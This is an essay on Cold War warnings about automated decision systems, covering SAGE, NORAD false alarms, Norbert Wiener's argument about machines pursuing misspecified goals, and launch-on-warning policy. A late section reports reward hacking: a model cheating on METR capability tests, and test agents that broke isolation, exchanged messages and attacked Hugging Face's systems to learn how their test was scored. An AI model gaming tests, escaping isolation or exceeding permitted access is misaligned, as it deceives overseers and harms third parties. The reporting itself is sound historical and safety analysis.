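# Cold War warnings about artificial intelligence and autonomous decision systems

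## Who gave the warnings and which machines they had in mind

Between the late 1940s and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, some mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers warned against letting machines make critical decisions, such as how to run factories, whether to launch a nuclear retaliation, and how to design better machines. Some of them feared that a machine would pursue the wrong goal or outgrow its makers. Others feared more mundane failures in missile-warning computers, such as a bad chip or a case no programmer had thought of. Many of these arguments reappeared decades later in the field of AI safety.

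An autonomous decision system is a machine that selects and starts an action without a person approving it. Few Cold War computers fit this definition. Most supplied information to people, who then decided. Much of the dispute was about how long that arrangement would last and how much those people really decided.

### What computers did, from 1950 to 1985

In 1950 hardly anyone in the industry believed that a computer could keep up with events as they happened. George Valley, a physicist at MIT, wanted one that would take in radar signals and direct fighters against Soviet bombers in flight. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project, the computer manufacturers he telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. He found a suitable machine at MIT, where Jay Forrester's group was building Whirlwind for a flight simulator. Whirlwind then had five 16-bit words of random-access memory,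 or 80 bits, but in September 1950 it received a radar signal over a telephone line and showed a passing aircraft on its screen.

That demonstration led to SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computer centres that combined radar data on approaching aircraft and guided interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles towards them. The first production computer, which weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes, went into service in July 1958. Each centre had two machines so that one could take over if the other failed, and both were down at once for less than four hours a year on average. So by 1960 a computer could track an air battle and help to direct it. But missiles were already overtaking the bombers SAGE was designed to stop, and its value was questionable by the time it became fully operational in 1963, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.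 Some sites nevertheless stayed in service until 1982.

The programs that AI researchers were writing in those years did much less important work. The best known played checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote it as a learning program, one that changes how it makes choices based on the results of earlier trials. It used a stored model of the board to look ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies. A game offers some 10<sup>40</sup> choices, far too many to search, so Samuel added two routines. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how the program evaluated a position. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune* magazine, reported that the program consistently beat Samuel by 1964. No chess program of the time played much better than an advanced novice.

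By 1972 the most important change for nuclear warning was in how machines were connected. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, watches for attack by air or missile. By its own account (NORAD 2018), it began operations in 1957 and moved into a tunnel complex under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1966. In 1972 it began to link its separate warning systems into a single network, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents. The hardware had changed less than one might expect, and nearly all computers still stored data in magnetic cores, which Forrester's group had developed for Whirlwind.

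NORAD's equipment was older than the desktop computers a small business could buy in 1985 and the expert systems AI companies were then selling. Expert systems are programs that reach conclusions by applying rules collected from human specialists. In August 1984 NORAD told the computer scientist Alan Borning that its five largest on-line computers were Honeywell 6080s. Borning (1987) notes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that engineers had designed that series in the mid-1960s mainly for batch processing, working through a queue of jobs rather than responding to data as they arrive. Slow procurement explains some of this. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in their inquiry report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced NORAD's system to a 1968 design that came on line only in 1979.

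### From the sensor to the president

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect and report a missile attack. A false alarm is a report of attack when no attack is under way.

A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one from a submarine just off the US coast could arrive within 10. Carter (1985) observed in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that there was very little anyone could do in that time to prepare American society. With warning, however, bombers and airborne command posts could take off before the warheads fell, and the president could get some idea of the size of the attack before he chose a response. Warning also made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor reports before any enemy warhead has exploded.

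The first sensors built to warn of a missile attack were the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which opened in Greenland, Alaska and England between 1960 and 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they gave 15 minutes' notice of an attack by land-based missiles. Satellites that could detect the heat of a rocket motor later increased this to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive.

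Hart and Goldwater describe the missile warning system as it stood in 1980. A satellite picked up a source of infrared light, and the system compared it with the known signatures of Soviet missiles. Radar then had to find the missile. The designers wanted both sensors because they depend on different physics, so a hot spot on the Earth's surface that triggered a false detection by satellite would probably not trigger one by radar. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, which gave officers two separate computations of a submarine attack to compare. Data from every other sensor reached the other three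 posts only through NORAD.

At each post, duty officers watched the displays and conferred when the data were ambiguous. The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which NORAD's commander judged whether the evidence indicated a threat. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences of this kind, and 78 more over detections that might have threatened North America. If the commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began the first steps to protect the forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, added the president. As of 1980, nobody had called one. Carter explains that formal authority to order the use of nuclear weapons lay with the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors.

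The Soviet Union had its own satellites, radars and central underground command post, reportedly some 50 kilometres from Moscow. Borning judged Soviet computer science to be several years behind American computer science, but added that Soviet military computers were among the most advanced the country could make. NORAD's computers, by contrast, lagged behind the best American technology. He could not establish whether the Soviet warning system had ever produced a false alarm. A paper on accidental nuclear war by a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences discussed American failures but did not mention whether there had been any Soviet ones. Outsiders later learned of Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s that could launch a partly automatic strike under specified conditions. The National Security Archive still says that only Russian declassification can clarify how it was developed. The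 public record of both the warnings and the machines therefore covers the United States more fully than the Soviet Union.

### Reporting, recommending and acting

Automation can be divided into three degrees. A machine *reports* when it presents what its sensors have found, as a BMEWS radar does when it puts incoming missiles on a screen. A machine *recommends* when it works out a course of action and leaves a person to approve it. SAGE mostly recommended. Its computer calculated where an interceptor should fly, while an operator assigned the aircraft and a pilot flew it. A machine *acts* when it starts the action itself, and only a machine that acts is an autonomous decision system.

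A system can have more control over some actions than others. During trials of a SAGE prototype in the 1950s, MIT Lincoln Laboratory connected Whirlwind, a computer on the ground, to the autopilot of a B-26 so that the computer steered the aircraft directly. The pilot caught sight of the target and let the autopilot complete the interception, though he could presumably have taken over the steering.

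A step can be almost automatic even when a person carries it out. Until the summer of 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force upon *any* indication of missile attack. He gave the order, but the rule left him nothing to judge. The command then changed the rule so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data that came directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater say that trained people weighed the data at every stage of the system and that only they could direct a response. That fairly describes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which senior civilian and military leaders would make many steps later, but it fits the first few minutes of an alert less well.

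The line between reporting and recommending was also blurring. By the mid-1980s military planners wanted "data fusion", in which computers merge information from many sources into a single picture of the situation. Borning understood why they wanted it but also saw the danger that, with more data and less time, people would have less chance to check the result. A fused picture is formally still a report, but someone's program has already grouped the signals, and the officer may have no time to ask how.

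### The people

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was the first to give such warnings. During the Second World War he helped design a new anti-aircraft gun, and that work led him and several colleagues to develop cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, and Wiener thought that much of what animals do follows the same pattern. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he described the fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic apparatus, with thermometers and photoelectric cells for senses and motors for muscles. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) presented the subject to a general audience. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the social problem it treats most fully is the displacement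 of workers by automatic factories. The book also warned of grave harm if governments let game-playing machines set military strategy. Wiener's argument was based on the purposes people give to machines and did not require the machines to be cleverer than people.

Other mathematicians, and the founders of artificial intelligence, asked what would happen if machines became cleverer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s supplied the theory of the general-purpose computer, suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines might eventually take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published a 1965 essay about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, built up AI research at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, who named the field in the mid-1950s,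 worked at Stanford, and Marvin Minsky at MIT. These men did not share a single position, and not all of them were sounding an alarm. Burck counted Minsky among the optimists and quoted his view that the coming era "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines."

Burck also recorded a fear that computers' ability to make neat decisions would tempt people to hand over important ones too, including moral and social decisions. He thought this worry would no longer matter if machines ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgment would then be better too. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, was the leading critic of the 1970s. He had written ELIZA, a simple conversation program, in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Unlike Burck, he argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to make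 certain decisions, however capable they become.

In the 1980s the warnings came from people whose job was to make large programs work. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US group, formed early in the decade over concerns about computing and nuclear war. Borning, an associate professor at the University of Washington, analyzed accidental war through his work with the group. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote in 1985 about the limits of proofs that a program is correct. That year the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program President Reagan had announced in 1983.

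Turing, Good and the AI founders were writing mostly about machines that did not exist, while the professionals of the 1980s were writing about machines in service or on order. The two kinds of warning need different evidence. An ultraintelligent machine has no failure record, so a reader of Good has to examine his premises and whether his conclusion follows from them. Forecasts with dates can be checked, and some were wrong. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck found that he still held to it in 1964. A computer first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997. The error counts against Simon's timing, but it is very little evidence of what a superior machine would do once built.

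Claims about NORAD's computers, by contrast, can be checked against inquiries, design documents and a history of faults, although that history is incomplete. Until June 1980 nobody recorded how often a computer or communications device spontaneously sent out a false message, and NORAD's spokesmen could only tell Hart and Goldwater that it might happen two or three times a year. Borning was correspondingly careful. He argued that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make the systems reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a failure, but he did not try to prove that they would fail. For SDI he had no operating history at all, and he saw no way to get one, since a full test under battle conditions would have required a nuclear war.

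## Machines that pursue the wrong purpose

A machine can work exactly as designed and still do harm if the goal its makers gave it differs from what they want. AI researchers now call such a goal a misspecified objective. Wiener described the problem in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version of it the following May.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the ideas that a machine always stays under its maker's control and that someone can step in at any time to change what it does. People drew these ideas from an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in.

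### Wiener's argument, step by step

The article wanders through chess theory, Nelson's naval tactics and the *Arabian Nights*, but its central argument has four steps.

1. A learning machine can become better at its task than the person who designed it. Wiener's example was Samuel's checkers program, which he said showed "a marked superiority" to its programmer after 10 to 20 playing hours. The program could consider only the factors on a fixed list. But it worked out for itself how much each factor should count, and its tactics could take its designer by surprise.

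2. People may understand the machine's methods only after it has acted. Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build. His worry was that "eventually" could be too late, since machines work much faster than people do. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to the sight of it.

3. The machine pursues the goal its makers stated, and they may have stated it incompletely. Whatever they left out has no influence on what it does.

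4. So if people cannot effectively interfere once the machine has started, they have to get the goal right beforehand. They had better be quite sure, Wiener wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a warning that the AI researcher Stuart Russell took up decades later.

The fourth step applies only to machines that act too quickly or too irrevocably for anyone to correct them. A bad goal matters much less in a machine that people can stop in time, but Wiener pointed out that an off switch does not guarantee that they can. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. An operator may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know when to use it. Nuclear missiles could arrive within minutes, so an operator would have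 little information and little time to act on it.

Wiener's most ordinary example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery is neither clever nor especially fast, but it can do this damage because the owner left demand out of his instruction and learns of the problem too late.

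In another of Wiener's examples, the instruction leaves out a limit on the *means*. The example comes from "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a talisman grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father gets what he asked for, but he had not thought to rule out getting it through his son's death.

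A master wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but Wiener argued that nobody can fully have both. He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He thought the danger of machines dominating people would grow in the same way as machines became more capable. The slave illustrates the four steps less well than the bottle factory, because a slave has wishes of his own.

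### A machine trained on war games

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war, and that simpler automatic devices probably already had a part in it. He gave no evidence for either belief. He argued that a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably have wiped out humanity, and the weapons would have changed too much between wars for the lessons to apply. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers do, and it would learn whatever the rules of the game rewarded. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, it might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

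A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a war game awards one point for each enemy target destroyed, out of a possible 100, and takes nothing else into account. A learning program tries three policies in thousands of simulated crises, with these average results:

| Policy | Enemy targets destroyed | Own cities lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and negotiate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
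| Retaliate only after a confirmed attack | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Launch everything at the first alert | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The program selects the third policy without any malfunction or malice. The scoring rule does not count lost cities, so the loss of 30 does not affect the choice, and any policy that sacrifices cities to hit more targets scores higher. An officer who watched only the scores would think the training was going well.

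The obvious repair is to subtract something for each city lost. If *T* is the number of targets destroyed, *C* the number of cities lost and *w* the penalty per city, the new rule is:

score = *T* − *wC*

With a penalty of 1, launching everything still scores highest, with 60 points to the second policy's 35. The second policy becomes the best choice only when the penalty is above 2, and holding fire only when it is above 8. Someone therefore has to remember to count the cities and also decide how many enemy targets each is worth, and the program will follow that number as literally as it followed the original rule.

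### What Wiener added in 1964

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener drew the same conclusion about war from Jacobs's story. A machine playing a war game will pursue victory even if this means exterminating its own side, unless its program explicitly makes survival part of victory. He argued that there were no experts to write that definition, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. People could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralization that would follow. Those who guessed that the damage would be small could pose as patriots, and the armed services and missile companies had their own reasons to prefer small guesses. On this account, the planners might leave the cities out of the score because it suited them. Wiener named no actual war game with this fault. He knew of nothing, he said, to contradict the idea that either superpower meant to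 let learning machines choose the moment of attack.

Wiener also explained why badly stated goals usually do little harm. People normally pursue a goal in stages, comparing the results so far with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. Wiener described this as feedback that goes through a person. If engineers put the whole feedback loop inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, that protection disappears, and the designer has to foresee every step instead of looking only a little way ahead. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

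Engineers of the time trusted a good deal in fail-safe devices, which make sure a machine breaks down harmlessly. A failing pump, for example, should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener thought such devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood but had very little value against dangers nobody had recognised. In the invented war game, a fail-safe device might stop the program from launching missiles when a radar link broke, but it would not correct a scoring rule that ignored the cities.

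The book's most practical suggestion concerns goals that nobody knows how to write down. Learning requires some test of success, and checkers has a clear one, unlike the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the Queen keeps changing the rules. Wiener placed translation between the two, because a person who knows both languages can recognise a good translation, but linguists could not reduce that judgment to formal rules. He therefore proposed that an expert translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises. This was a considerable change from his 1960 article, in which he had asked people to make sure of the purpose before they started the machine. He now accepted that for many tasks they cannot, and he kept a person in the process to supply what the rules leave out.

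Wiener placed much of the blame on people who did not want to think. Some of the "gadget worshipers", as he called them, wanted to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device they did not fully understand but assumed to be objective. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness."

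### How Samuel's program learned

Wiener's main evidence for the first step was a single program, which Samuel described in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. It then scored the positions it had reached and worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that it would choose the highest-scoring move at its own turns and that its opponent would choose the lowest-scoring one. This procedure, called minimax, gave the current position a value and identified the best move.

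The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + *c*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>16</sub>*f*<sub>16</sub>

Each *f* measured how the two sides compared on one feature of the board, and each *c* was the weight the program gave to that feature. Wiener gave the example of three features: a player's command of the board, the mobility of his pieces and their number. A designer might weight these 9:4:4, and experience might show that 10:3:2 wins more games. The version of the program that learned general lessons from play did so mostly by changing the weights.

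The program decided which weights to change by comparing the score it had saved for the position at its previous move with a value for the current position, based on looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight. If it was negative, they needed less. The program tracked how often each feature's contribution had the same sign as delta and set the weights accordingly. It used only 16 of its 38 features at a time and replaced those that repeatedly proved uninformative.

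The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, its largest weight was set to zero, on the assumption that its learning had gone wrong. The program played extremely poorly at the start of the first series of 28 games, but by the end people were describing it as "a better-than-average player". Its learning was erratic, however. Bad play by its opponent easily misled it, and it gave new features too much weight on too little evidence. Samuel corrected these faults and ran a second series, which was much more stable.

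According to Samuel, the program could learn to play better than its author in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". Wiener's figure of 10 to 20 hours is longer, so he did not exaggerate the speed. The two figures may be compatible, because the 28 games averaged 68 moves each and would have taken about 16 hours at Samuel's usual limit of about 30 seconds a move.

The program had achieved less in that time than Wiener's article suggested. Wiener acknowledged in 1964 that Samuel was no expert at checkers and reported that, after a little instruction and practice, Samuel could beat the program again. (Burck wrote in October 1964 that the program won consistently.) The first step of the argument requires only that a machine outplay its designer for a time, and Wiener and Samuel agreed that this one had.

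The checkers program in Samuel's paper could change most of its weights, but Samuel himself had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and practice would only have made it better at this.

In a 1959 footnote, Samuel also described how his program could pass its own test without learning anything about checkers. The program judged its scoring by whether the score of a position agreed with the value it found later. It could have passed perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, because delta, the difference between the two values, would always have been zero. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in its scoring.

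### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the same sentence. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or lesser ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

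Samuel held to this position for the rest of the decade and beyond. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce unemployment caused by technology. In 1964 he told Burck that the checkers program used no information or techniques beyond human reach. He said it beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs to change their own rules one day and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. People would need a still greater understanding to do that, so they would stay ahead of the machines. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but he thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having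 a heart attack on the same night.

By 1981 Samuel's tone was harsher. The mathematician P. R. Masani had asked him to comment on a paper about automatic machinery that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) found that paper level-headed, but wrote that in later works such as the *Science* article, Wiener had shown "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that those fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. The surviving file contains several drafts, so Masani may not have received all of this wording. One draft quotes Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of the machine came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion still held.

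### Does the argument need a machine with a will?

Samuel was very probably right that the machines of his time had no will, but Wiener doesn't claim otherwise in any of his four steps. Neither the bottle factory nor the program in the invented war game has wishes. Samuel's objection does count against Wiener's comparison with a slave and his references to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had imagined machines taking control of mankind. The argument about purpose is just as strong without those passages. The sentence of Wiener's that Samuel endorsed in 1981 is close to a summary of it.

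In 1964 Wiener gave a fuller answer to the claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. He wrote that, in one sense, the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But the designer had not foreseen all of its new habits, he added, or he would have had no difficulty in beating it. Samuel's phrase about the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance" is also ambiguous, because a programmer can specify something other than what he intends. In give-away checkers the two differ by a single sign. A programmer who gets that sign wrong has put the mistake into the machine himself, but the result is still not what he wanted.

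Samuel has a better case on control. His program regularly printed its most important weights, and he could return it by hand to an earlier state. When its learning went wrong, he found out why and changed the procedure. Wiener said that learning machines "most definitely" escaped from the completely effective control of their makers, but his evidence was that they won games, which does not show that their makers were unable to stop them. The checkers program supports the first step of the argument, and the give-away case illustrates the third on a very small scale. Neither shows that people will fail to notice a bad goal in time to correct it. Wiener had only imagined cases of such a failure, and in one of them the owner of the bottle factory could have noticed the problem by looking in his warehouse. Weizenbaum later made a stronger case about programs that had become too complicated for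 anyone to understand.

By 1981 Samuel could also point out that 20 years had passed and computers had done far more good than harm. This is fair evidence against anyone who had expected disaster soon, but weaker evidence against Wiener, who set no date and was writing about machines that learned, acted quickly and were hard to interrupt. Few computers in use during those years had all three properties.

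### Reward hacking by AI agents

Some AI systems now come much closer to that description, and researchers have named the behaviour that worried Wiener. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal statement of a goal without achieving what the system's makers intended. Researchers often call it *reward hacking* when the goal is a reward or score used in training. Samuel's hypothetical program that scored the number of squares on the board would have been an early example.

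METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in June 2026 on cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were supposed to measure the length of the tasks the model could complete, and METR did not consider its results robust. A model that cheats can score well without doing the work being tested, so the score no longer measures what the model can do.

In a much more serious case that July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing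 the answers.

The timing fits Wiener's second step well. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The link to the third step is less certain. The agents seem to have focused more on the scoring than on the task it was meant to measure, but METR had to infer their motive from what they wrote and did. The agents' isolation had also failed, which a better scoring rule would not have fixed.

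## Decisions too fast for people: launch on warning and automatic retaliation

Wiener had worried about machines that finish their work before anyone can correct them. In nuclear planning, the flight time of the enemy's missiles limited how long officers had to respond, and they relied on computers because people could not process the sensor data in time. Borning thought that neither superpower could have run its nuclear forces without computers. It was unclear how much of the decision to retaliate people could keep for themselves.

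Launch on warning made that question urgent, because the order has to go out before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative, known as riding out the attack, is to absorb the strike and retaliate only after confirming that it took place. Some writers of the period used "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, while others meant a stricter policy that required better evidence, such as a report of an explosion.

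### Where the thirty minutes go

Satellite data took minutes to process, and radar could not detect an intercontinental missile until about halfway through its flight. Once the officers had conferred and contacted the president, he had to decide in time for the order to reach the silos and the missiles to launch before the incoming warheads arrived.

The table shows three cases, with times in minutes. The flight times and the radar time come from Borning and Carter. The other figures are illustrative assumptions, although the three minutes for the officers' conference is about how long one lasted during a false alarm in June 1980.

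| | Land-based missile, waiting for radar | Land-based missile, satellite data only | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Detection | −15 | −2 | −2 |
| Officers' conference | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sending the order and launching | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| **Left for the decision** | **5** | **18** | **−2** |

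On these assumptions, a president who waits for radar has five minutes to decide, and one who accepts satellite data alone has 18. If a submarine attacks from near the coast, the order comes two minutes too late even if he decides instantly. These figures also depend on someone finding him at once and on the communications working. Carter wrote that a launch under attack would require near-perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders on hand at the moment of attack and rapid transmission of the order. To show how quickly small chances of failure add up, he invented a limited war in which eight things had to go right, each with a probability of 90%. Events followed the strategists' plan only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43).

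The submarine case was less hopeless for the silos than the table suggests. In 1985 the Soviet missiles best able to destroy silos were the accurate land-based ones, and Carter expected these to arrive 10 to 20 minutes after the first submarine warheads exploded. The United States was planning satellite sensors that could locate each explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre. With these, a president could wait for proof that nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil and still launch before the silos were hit. But he would have to survive the first explosions. His airborne command post, a Boeing 747, needed several minutes to take off, so a surprise submarine attack might destroy it on its airfield.

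### Why accurate missiles made an early launch attractive

Borning traced the pressure to launch early to improvements in accuracy, which made missiles in their silos more vulnerable to attack. The Titan II, an older American missile, had a reported accuracy of 1,300 metres, meaning half its warheads would land within that distance of the target. For a version of the newer Minuteman III, the figure was 280 metres. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so landing 4.6 times closer has about the same effect as making the warhead 100 times more powerful. Soviet missiles had improved similarly.

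A country whose silos can no longer protect its missiles can still launch them before the enemy warheads arrive. Carter described the choice that leaders might think they faced as "use 'em or lose 'em". The pressure to launch early was greater on the Soviet Union, which kept a larger share of its nuclear weapons on land. Accurate missiles did not threaten American submarines at sea, and Carter pointed out that these could retaliate without reliable warning or rapid communications. But American doctrine required that land-based missiles, bombers and submarines each be able to retaliate.

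In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, reported on where to base the new MX missile. The Reagan administration then gave up looking for a safer arrangement and proposed putting the missiles in existing Minuteman silos. When senators asked about the plan in May, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly answered that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". They would not say whether the United States was moving towards launching under attack.

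The Soviet government faced a similar problem when NATO planned to deploy the Pershing II in Western Europe, which could hit a Soviet target in 12 minutes or less with a reported accuracy of 30 metres. Missiles from submarines in the Arctic had been able to reach the Soviet Union since the 1960s, but no earlier weapon had combined such a short flight with such accuracy. Analysts disagreed about whether the Pershing II could reach the command centres around Moscow. Soviet officials threatened to respond with launch on warning, but in March 1983 Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov categorically denied that the Soviet Union was adopting it. He later said that it had put more nuclear-armed submarines off the American coasts, which would also give Washington less time to respond.

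### The dispute over launching early

The case for launch on warning rests on deterrence. An attacker has little reason to fire at silos he expects to be empty, even if he isn't certain. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy could not know whether, or under what conditions, the United States would use it. Launch on warning also seemed simpler than the other ways of protecting the missiles. Schaefer's *Launch On Warning* (1981), an article for an activist magazine, described a plan to shuttle MX missiles between many shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know where to aim. The system would have been slow and expensive to build, and the Soviet Union might have aimed at every shelter. Schaefer opposed both this plan and launch on warning.

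Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, wanted the United States to be able to launch under attack if its submarines ever became vulnerable, and he worked out a detailed scheme for doing so. On detecting a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles and keep the rest of the force in its silos. The missiles could fly unarmed until a coded radio command armed them, so a mistaken launch need not end in nuclear explosions. The procedure would be settled in advance, and the president, or whoever had succeeded to his authority, would decide only whether a massive attack was under way. He would rely on several infrared satellites and not wait for radar. In the table's terms, the scheme would have gained 13 minutes by giving up a check with a second kind of sensor.

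Schaefer reported that Garwin also made a moral argument. Missiles reserved for this purpose would be aimed at cities rather than silos, since the Soviet silos would presumably be empty by then. The United States therefore could not use them to destroy Soviet missiles in a surprise first strike. Garwin admitted that a mistaken launch would remain possible despite his safeguards, but he thought the policy's moral advantage justified the risk.

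Garwin used a calculation to argue that an accidental launch was very unlikely. A missile would fire only after receiving a secret 20-digit code. There are 10<sup>20</sup> possible codes, so if electrical noise produced 1,000 random ones a minute, or about 500 million a year, the chance of hitting the right one would be roughly one in 190 billion a year. Borning accepted the calculation in a narrow sense but called it "most misleading" because it left out everything else that could go wrong. The code protects against a launch that nobody ordered, but not against one ordered by a president who believes a false satellite warning, because he will send the correct code. Borning also objected that arming the missiles in flight would not make a mistake harmless, because Soviet officers might see 50 missiles coming towards them and have no way of knowing that they were unarmed.

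Other critics had different objections. Herbert York, the former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought in 1969 that launch on warning was technically workable but feared what it would do after a false alarm or a small or accidental Soviet attack. In a 1979 study, RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, objected that even if the computers made no errors, launching under attack would let the Soviet Union control when the United States used its land-based missiles. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control negotiator, doubted that the policy met a real danger. He argued that even a perfect attack on the silos would destroy less than a third of the American strategic force, and that no aggressor could see any advantage in that. His argument seems the most damaging because it removes the need to launch quickly, whereas better sensors might answer some of the other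 objections.

One proposed safeguard was to activate launch on warning only in a crisis. A false alarm at other times would then do less harm, since nobody would be ready to launch. Borning thought this amounted to admitting that the warning system could not be fully trusted. It would also mean relying on a doubtful system when caution mattered most. He saw launch on warning as one point on a scale of how long a country waits before it retaliates. In his view, the pressure to retaliate quickly came from reliance on fixed targets and from new weapons that threatened them.

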